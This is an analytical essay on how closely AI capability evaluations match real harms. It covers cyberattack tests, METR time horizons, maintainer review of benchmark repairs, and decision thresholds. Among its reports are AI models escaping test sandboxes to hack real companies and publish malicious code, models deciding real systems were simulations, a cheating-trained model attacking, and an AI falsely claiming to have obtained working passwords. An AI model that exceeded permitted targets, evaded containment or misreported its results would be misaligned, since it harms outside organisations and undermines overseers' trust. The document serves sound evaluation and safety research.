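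The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found all four at least once. They concluded that it had trouble recognising where a weakness might be, rather than exploiting it. Puzzles remove much of this difficulty. An attacker who knows where to look could also get much more out of such an agent than its unaided score suggests.

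This test still differed from a real attack. Ten hours is much less than the week or two that professionals usually spend on such work. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The researchers also had too few participants to test whether the differences were statistically significant, and the models are now old.

### A real espionage campaign

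Real misuse offers a rare check on the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

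Benchmark results had not made such a campaign look likely. Lin and colleagues note that leading models solved about half or less of the tasks in several security benchmarks while attackers were already using AI successfully. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks leave out important features of real attacks. But an attacker with thirty targets doesn't need a reliable agent, and people could still have done the hardest part if AI did 80–90% of the work.

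No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, months after the campaign. So a model that cannot complete a simulated attack alone can still help a skilled group break into real organisations. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

The live network test did reproduce one of Claude's faults. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the system had sent it back to the login page. Only 55% of the 11 weaknesses it reported when running on GPT-5 were valid. A capture-the-flag score would not normally reveal this fault because a wrong answer earns no points, but in an espionage campaign somebody has to check every claim.

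The figures on the campaign come from Anthropic alone, and one campaign cannot show how often such attacks happen or succeed.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level for computer security. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

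On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents three main pieces of evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It used them to take control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and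 to give an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

The expert assessments were hardly proxies at all, because Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in real systems, as the threshold describes, though without attacking a victim. It is uncertain whether Astra could do the same in *many* critical systems, since a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI also doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts helped, although the threshold rules out human intervention. The company's summary of the level is a little looser, describing a model that works "without a person guiding each step".

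Irregular's tests covered many more products and had more mixed results. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and a modern phone, but it solved fewer than half of the challenges and had no success against "fully hardened targets". For the browser attack, the testers had switched off the protective layer that normally contains such an intrusion, whereas OpenAI's experts reported an attack that got past that layer. The two accounts may use "hardened" for different degrees of protection. The threshold depends on the same word, so a stricter reading of it could put Astra below the threshold.

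None of the tests in OpenAI's announcement involved a complete attack on an organisation, so they provide little direct evidence on the condition about planning and carrying out new attacks. Zero Energy, three months later, came closer to testing that condition because the models received only a goal, had no planted route to follow and invented techniques as they went. It is less clear whether its target counts as hardened, because Windows protections were disabled and nobody was there to respond to an alarm.

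## Evidence from software and AI research

In software, evaluators can compare a test directly with the real task because the real task is legal. For example, they can have a model fix a bug in a widely used program, then ask the program's maintainers whether they would accept the fix.

Most AI research is software work. AI developers' safety thresholds cover it because a model that could automate AI research might bring more dangerous models sooner. For these thresholds, the task of concern is ordinary AI research itself.

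### How METR builds a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built METR's first version from 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest took up to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted the curve

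P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the length of the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

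The curve assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 models and the 228 tasks in METR's later suite. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

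When a model attempted the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent and the odds of success had depended only on task length. So a model with a one-hour horizon reliably completes some one-hour tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each, and the difference depends on something besides length. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically valuable work in which the time humans took predicted models' success poorly. Matching a proxy to its target by length may therefore work tolerably within software but badly in other domains.

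### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues suspected that *messiness* accounts for part of the difficulty that task length does not measure. They listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than tests, and recorded which of them each of their longer tasks had. The list includes mistakes that cannot be undone, a situation that changes while the model works, limited resources, an opponent who exploits the model's errors, and no way to check the answer. An attack on a defended network would have several of these features.

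Each additional messiness feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The messiness score explained a quarter of the variation that length did not. However, the tasks averaged only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. If the effect stayed the same size, going from 3.2 features to 9 would lower a model's success rate by 47 percentage points, but these tasks can't be used to check that figure because none is messy enough.

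METR wants natural tasks with mundane difficulties, but some of the substitutes it recommends are cleaner than the originals. It suggests replacing "create a video game that humans can play", which a person would have to play and judge, with building a payment system that has to pass automated tests. It also suggests replacing the task of watching a large network for an attack with reading the network's logs afterwards. This avoids setting up many machines but removes the time pressure.

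Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Kwa and colleagues warn that they based the messiness ratings on features they had noticed were difficult for current models, so the ratings may exaggerate the effect of messiness and may suit much later models less well.

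Changes that make a task messier for people can also help a model. In one experiment, researchers altered a task that involved finding a fact in a report in a folder of documents. They gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its attempts instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact name given in the question, found nothing because the report's name was slightly different, and guessed.

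### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

The easiest way to score a repair is to run automatic tests on it. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 repairs that the PACE researchers tried to predict, uses such tests. Its problems come from 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In those projects, a maintainer reviews each proposed change, or *pull request*, before merging it into the program.

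METR compared the two standards on a small scale, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. In its larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the changes in the main comparison had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which were which.

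The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automatic pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 to 24 percentage points. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

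The result was much the same when METR counted every change that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about details doesn't explain the gap. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others for breaking a different part of the program or failing to fix the fault.

Part of the gap is probably due to elicitation. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would usually revise the change after review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

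The gap would also shrink if the target were a cyberattack, because a badly written exploit that works is as dangerous as a tidy one. Only functional failures would then make the tests misleading. More of the maintainers' objections would count in AI research, where colleagues have to build on the code.

Automatic tests can also understate ability. The tests that accompany a pull request check one particular change, so they can be too strict for judging other solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains. METR had maintainers look at a few changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected solution for one problem out of 27, which is too few to change METR's result much. Epoch AI nevertheless labels the benchmark "Flawed".

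### Horizons longer than the tasks

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's published series of time horizons ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and gave no upper figure because its suite has too few long tasks. In June, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The higher figure is about nine times the length of the suite's longest task.

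A time-horizon estimate close to the length of the suite's longest tasks depends on very few results. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with what Kwa and colleagues found. If the model solves half of the 30-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 30 hours. If it solves 80% of them, its 80% horizon is 30 hours, so its 50% horizon is 150 hours. With ten such tasks and one attempt at each, scoring three attempts differently could multiply the estimate by about five. A developer with a threshold anywhere between 11 and 270 hours could not have used the June result to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it.

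In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam gives a much lower 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which he read off an OpenAI chart of performance on the company's own research tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's suite is 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times as long. The two figures come from different tasks and different companies' models, and one is a reading from a graph, so the factor of 12 does not measure the difference between clean tests and real research.

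Evaluations may also use different people as the baseline. METR mostly times outsiders who have never seen the code. Kwa and colleagues collected a few real repairs to one of METR's own programs and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed in about 30 attempts. Overall, the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and much worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

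If OpenAI's task lengths describe researchers who already know the code, 15 minutes of their work would take an outsider between 75 minutes and four and a half hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is within that range. The whole difference between the two time horizons could therefore come from whose time each one measures, although research tasks may well be messier too.

### Two unpublished research questions

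Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human reviewers instead of automatic scoring. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, then had researchers who wrote those papers review the agents' work as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike what it was prepared for. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up or recall them from training.

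Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics processors and full web access. The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

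The agents mostly failed because of poor judgement. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. They repeatedly had another AI agent review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

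Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore less likely to come from a fault in one company's model or tools. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work.

The tasks were also long. The human researchers had spent months on their papers, so based on METR's time horizons, we would expect the agents to fail even if the questions had been as tidy as a benchmark's. But length does not fully explain the failures, because an agent stopped exploring after five hours with half its budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also allowed an extra day, which did not rescue either paper.

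As in computer security, an agent that fails alone may still be useful to a skilled person, who could choose the direction and recognise dead ends. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies resembles these two questions. Much of it may instead consist of improving a known measure, such as training speed, which agents can pursue with automatic feedback. If most of it does, the existing automatic benchmarks are closer to the target task than the two case studies are.

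### How large the gap is and whether it is shrinking

The 24-point gap in METR's study of maintainers can be roughly converted into a difference in task length. On the curve used above, success would drop from 50% to 26% if the tasks became about 3.4 times as long. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, they would make up that difference in about a year. This conversion gives only an idea of scale, because it applies a curve from METR's suite to a different benchmark. By this estimate, automatic tests of small repairs somewhat overstate how useful models are in practice, but not by enough to be reassuring for long. The gap is larger for open-ended research, since the agents did the engineering and still produced nothing publishable, but its size can't be estimated from two rejections.

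The most likely common cause is the lack of a reliable automatic check. A benchmark repair is finished when the tests pass, but maintainers and scientific reviewers apply standards that nobody has fully written down. After reading the records of failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues also reported that models struggled without clear feedback and often failed to look for information they needed. But they estimated only the combined effect of their 16 features, and the other studies changed several features at once, so we can't yet say how much any single feature contributes.

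For forecasting, a constant gap matters less than a growing one. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if real horizons were half as long as measured, AI systems would reach month-long software tasks only about seven months later. If horizons took twice as long to double, the delay would be nearly five years. For decisions about an existing model, even a constant gap matters, because it can put the model on the wrong side of a threshold.

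There is only weak evidence that the gap between automatic pass rates and acceptance by maintainers is widening. In METR's study, acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than pass rates, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR kept only models that had led the field at their release. In one of the three projects, the gap was narrowing.

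The reasons for rejection did change. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passes fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. The case studies from 2026 are consistent with this shift, since newer models handled the engineering and failed on harder judgements. The measured gap will also narrow as models approach full marks on a test, if their real performance keeps improving.

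## What more realistic tests cost

Evaluators don't make every test as realistic as they can, even if realistic tests are better evidence about real harm. One reason is expense, as the laboratory trial of novices showed. A realistic test can also measure ability less accurately than an artificial one, or cause real damage, and fixing one of these problems often makes another worse.

### Refusals

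A realistic test is more likely to look harmful, and if a model refuses it, evaluators learn almost nothing about the model's ability. For example, METR says an agent might decline a highly realistic hacking task for ethical reasons.

Refusals distort a measurement most when they are counted as ordinary failures. Suppose a model refuses half the time and succeeds in 60% of the remaining runs. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures would give it a score of 30%, halving its apparent ability. A more realistic version of the test might provoke more refusals and lower the score further, which the evaluator could easily mistake for a sign that the realistic version was harder.

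METR describes a trade-off between how relevant a task is to the threat and how safe it appears. It prefers harmless tasks with the same demands as the harmful ones, such as its exercise on making a model talk about mathematics, but it will accept a task that triggers refusals if there is no good alternative. Testing a model with fewer safeguards also reduces refusals, but leaves less protection if the test goes wrong.

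### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations, gained internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. CSIS adds that the models obtained solutions to the test, so the evaluation also failed as a measurement.

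The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In each of the three incidents, the model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests.

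In one of these exercises, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

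In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* explains that the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit eight times. A fault in the set-up kept the session running, and the model broke into an outsider's system instead. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

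Meta and Google had similar incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta said Irregular had wrongly allowed the model to use the internet. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. One of those cases also involved a shared name. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said the model stopped each time before doing further damage. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the companies whose models compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them.

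Most of this damage could have been avoided without making the tests less realistic. An imitation company on a properly sealed network can be as realistic as evaluators want without putting a real company at risk. But realism did contribute. Test networks usually include lifelike details, so, as Anthropic points out, a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. Evaluators may also want internet access because real attackers have it. UK AISI deliberately provided it in one test, and Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

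Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered external evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, the company's own. Both had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run these tests without internet access by default, and to check beforehand that the environment is sealed and the challenge solvable. The prompt must state which systems the model may attack, and a monitor must end any run in which the model goes beyond them. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

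These rules are sensible, but they make a test less like an attack. Having no internet access makes the task harder, while the guarantee of a solution and the list of permitted targets make it easier.

### Few attempts

Realistic tests tend to be expensive, so evaluators run them only a few times. The early Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of AISI's simulated networks, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% confidence interval. If a developer had to add safeguards at a success rate of 50%, this result wouldn't show whether the model had reached it. Ten failures in a row would be only moderately reassuring, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in 20.

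An evaluator needs about 80 attempts to measure a success rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168, so 80 runs at that price would cost about $13,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But Lin and colleagues paid security professionals $2,000 each, so 80 of them would cost $160,000, not including the network or the staff to supervise them.

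A less realistic test can produce a much more precise number. To study the Claude incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. An automated auditor constructed the model's surroundings. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which gives a range of about 75% to 88% for the true rate. This range accounts only for chance variation between runs of this simulation. Anthropic says it is unsure how realistic the exercise is, and that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

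Repeating a realistic task wouldn't show how a model does on other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, so an evaluator may learn little from ten runs on one network about how the model would do on another. An evaluator who can afford 80 runs would often learn more from ten on each of eight networks than from all 80 on one, but building the networks may be the most expensive part.

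METR recommends giving partial scores, as AISI does when it counts the steps a model completes, instead of only a pass or a fail. METR also suggests making easier versions of a hard task by giving the model more guidance or doing part of the work in advance. Evaluators can run the easier versions often and the full task only a few times.

### Changing services and familiar tasks

A test that uses a live service may change between testing one model and testing the next. METR gives the example of a task in which an agent has to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI could update ChatGPT at any time, so METR would rather use an open-source model running on the test machine. Tests with human participants can also vary, because one person playing a fraud victim may be much more suspicious than another.

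Suppose one model succeeds in 40% of its attempts on a live service in March, and its successor succeeds in 55% in September. The successor may be more capable, or the service may have become easier to attack. The evaluator could find out by testing the older model again in September, but this doubles the cost of the comparison. Testing both models on a frozen copy of the service avoids the problem but is somewhat less realistic.

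Real tasks are also more likely than invented ones to be in a model's training data, because people who find flaws in widely used software often publish a description and a fix. METR prefers unreleased competition challenges to well-known ones whose solutions are online. It warns that checking whether a current model remembers a solution is not enough, because a later model may have memorised it in more detail.

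Evaluators can avoid testing models on answers they saw in training by using very recent material, as OpenAI did with browser flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026. Such a test stays new only until developers train a model on data that includes the answers, so somebody has to keep finding more flaws.

### When a model recognises the test

The drawbacks of realistic tests described so far are reasons to accept a more artificial one. But a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it, which can distort the result.

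Researchers usually measure recognition by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but a model doesn't always write down everything that affects its decision. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

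In the simulated hacking exercise, every run in which a model did severe harm included reasoning that some part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 did such harm in 82% of its runs, so it described something as fake in at least 82% of all its runs. In 76% of the harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

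The same calculation gives a minimum of 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The true figures could be much higher, because a model may also have recognised the simulation in runs where it did no harm. However, Anthropic reports that these newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was simulated. That conclusion was correct, and Anthropic suspects that details of the exercise sometimes revealed it. For example, a language model had written the messages that supposedly came from people, and they could read that way.

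More realistic surroundings might not solve this. In the incidents, Mythos 5 was using the real internet but repeatedly described it as a simulation. It treated the correct date, in 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and at first decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet.

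Anthropic later gave nine models the transcripts of three incidents, each cut off just before a harmful step, and asked whether the systems were real. For the Opus 4.7 incident, nearly every model almost always answered yes. For the other two, Mythos 5.1 did best, answering yes about 65% and 79% of the time, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 answered yes 0% to 22% of the time.

The context seems to have mattered more than how the systems looked. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic also suspects that models tend to conclude that they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. An evaluator who pays for a more convincing network may therefore gain little if the instructions still suggest an exercise. But the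 instructions in these incidents explicitly described a simulation, so they are weaker evidence about tests whose instructions leave open whether the systems are real.

### Ability and behaviour

A model that recognises a test of how it tends to behave may act better or worse than it would in real work. Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they recognise an evaluation. In its simulated exercise, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they described the environment as a simulation. The exercise would then overstate how often they do harm in real work, provided that they recognise real work as real, which Mythos 5 did not do reliably.

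It is also unclear how far a model's stated belief explains its behaviour. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident after editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more realistic test may therefore change what a model writes about the situation without changing what it does.

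When a test measures ability, a model that takes a harmful-looking task for an exercise may be more willing to attempt it, so it refuses less and the test better measures what it can do. The main worry is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's figures don't show how common that is, because they record whether models took harmful actions, not whether they held back.

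Tests of willingness and tests of skill therefore need to be realistic in different ways. When Anthropic recreated the attack on Hugging Face in a simulation, it made the technical steps easy because it wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This design would be useless for measuring hacking ability, which requires flaws that are as hard to find and exploit as real ones. In a test of ability, though, the model can know that the company is invented as long as it still tries its best.

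## Why closeness has no agreed definition, and how decisions are made without one

Even with unlimited money and a perfectly sealed laboratory, an evaluator would still have to decide how closely a test must match the harmful task. A definition of "close enough" is much easier to write than to apply. For example, we could say that a test is close enough for ruling out an ability if at least 95% of the systems capable of the harmful task would pass it. Some of the obstacles to applying that definition are practical, and better experiments could remove them, but others would remain however good the experiments became.

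### Nobody measures the target

To estimate that percentage, an evaluator has to know which systems can do the harmful task. For weapons, the experiment that would show this is possible in principle, but law and ethics forbid it. This obstacle mostly disappears when the task is lawful, as when METR asked software maintainers whether they would accept a model's repairs.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the harder case of finding out whether an advanced AI system would misbehave on its own initiative. Developers can't safely put the system where it could do serious harm and watch, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results matter. The paper calls this judgement a *fuzzy* task, meaning one with no clear criteria for a good answer, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Physicists could recover from bad judgements because later work exposed them.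 In the nineteenth century they widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give up the idea. But a developer who wrongly clears a dangerous AI system may discover the mistake only when the system causes a catastrophe.

Adding more proxies helps less than one might expect, because they often share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Capability tests can also share assumptions. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being capable of some harm, and a capable system is half as likely as an incapable one to fail each of ten tests. After the system fails all ten, the chance that it is capable drops to about 0.02% if the tests are independent, but only to 11% if they amount to one test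 repeated.

### Closeness depends on the solver

Closeness is hard to define even in principle, because whether success on one task predicts success on another depends on how the solver does them. Two tasks can therefore be close for people and far apart for language models. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify proxies for AI systems acting alone, which might cause harm in ways a human wouldn't, without needing the skills the proxy tests.

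AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues describe a research agent that writes a test for *scheming* (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it in a file with "scheming" in its name, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. If people can't anticipate how models fail, there is some reason to doubt their judgment of which tasks are alike for a model.

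The relation between two tasks may also change from one generation of models to the next. Developers often test for *precursor* abilities, which they expect to appear before a dangerous one, so that they can stop training in time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the precursor must appear long enough before the dangerous ability for evaluators to notice it. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. But nobody has a good general method for establishing which ability will come first, and two abilities may appear together if they have a common cause. Evaluators can re-estimate the relation for every generation, but the dangerous model may already exist by then.

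### A distance has no direction

A single closeness score can't show that a test is better for ruling out an ability than for ruling one in, or the reverse. For example, testing an easy but necessary step of a harmful task is much better for ruling out the ability than for ruling it in. This is an obstacle in principle, but a manageable one, because an evaluator can report one figure for ruling out and another for ruling in.

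Even for one purpose, a stronger claim about what a model can do requires evaluation tasks that more closely match the real ones. Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, notes that one reader might take a high score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to mean that a model can write a research paper, while another only wants help with high-school homework.

### Attackers choose their route

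A proxy can match one route to harm perfectly and be no use for the others. Suppose there are ten independent routes, and evaluators have reduced the chance that a model would succeed on each to 5%. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

To bring this overall chance down to 5%, evaluators would have to reduce each route's chance to about 0.5%, which requires ten far more reliable proxies. Real routes usually share steps, so they aren't independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, the overall chance would be 5%, and it can't exceed 50% however the routes are related. Evaluators can use this overlap by testing a step that every known route requires.

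Barnett and Thiergart worry about routes to harm that nobody has listed. An unanticipated route to the same harm makes a proxy task inadequate, however closely the task matches the route the evaluators had in mind. Evaluators can find more routes with time and expertise, but showing that the list is complete is probably impossible in principle. For misuse by people, though, the list only needs to be as good as the attackers' own.

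### A distance sets no threshold

Even if a perfect index of closeness existed and a proxy scored 0.9 on it, the developer wouldn't know whether 0.9 was enough, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let R be how many times worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. Restricting the model is the better choice whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + R). This threshold is about 4.8% if R is 20 and 2.0% if R is 50.

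In the earlier invented example, a system that failed the easy necessary step still had a 2.4% chance of being capable. A developer who sets R at 20 would clear that system, and one who sets it at 50 would restrict it, even though they agree on every fact about the test. No measurement can settle their disagreement, because it is about how bad the two mistakes are.

### Declaring the assumption

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should have to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for tests of existing models (complete threat modelling, valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation) and seven more for forecasts about future models. They want regulators to stop development of a high-risk system if its developer can't show that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

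This would be a drastic rule, since Barnett and Thiergart also think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They think developers should probably run evaluations even when the assumptions are unjustified, because the results are still informative about what models can do. They object only to using the results to argue that a system is safe.

One reply is that a proxy can support a decision without being valid in every case, if the evaluator can show that its error rate is within a limit, even without knowing the exact rate. In the earlier example of the easy necessary step, the starting probability that the system is capable is 20%, and half of incapable systems fail. A developer with R = 20 can then clear a system that fails as long as no more than 10% of capable systems would fail too. With R = 50, the limit is 4%.

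Barnett and Thiergart could answer that somebody still has to justify the limit. I think this reply works reasonably well for an amateur following a known procedure, because evaluators can run harmless versions of the steps and see how often competent people or models fail them. It is much weaker for an AI system acting alone, because evaluators have no comparable systems whose failures they can count, and the ways a system could fail the proxy but still succeed at the harm are the ones they haven't thought of. Publishing the assumptions is a good idea in either case, since outsiders can only challenge a 4% error rate if it is written down.

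### Judgement, margins and deeper tests

Developers usually rely on experts to say whether a test is representative, which treats closeness as a resemblance that experienced people can recognise. Experts' judgements have a mixed record, as the surprises in the laboratory trial of novices showed. Developers could first ask experts to predict results on pairs of harmless tasks, then give more weight to those who predict well.

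Developers can also leave a safety margin, for instance by adding safeguards while a model's score is still well below the level that would worry them. This assumes that the error from using a substitute task has a known maximum, in the same units as the score. Even a 60-point margin would have been smaller than the gains Glazunov and Brand got from better prompting and tools.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs *scalable evaluations* before every major release. These are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. *Deep dives*, which take more resources, then provide further evidence on whether the automated tests are right. They can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. A group of OpenAI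 leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

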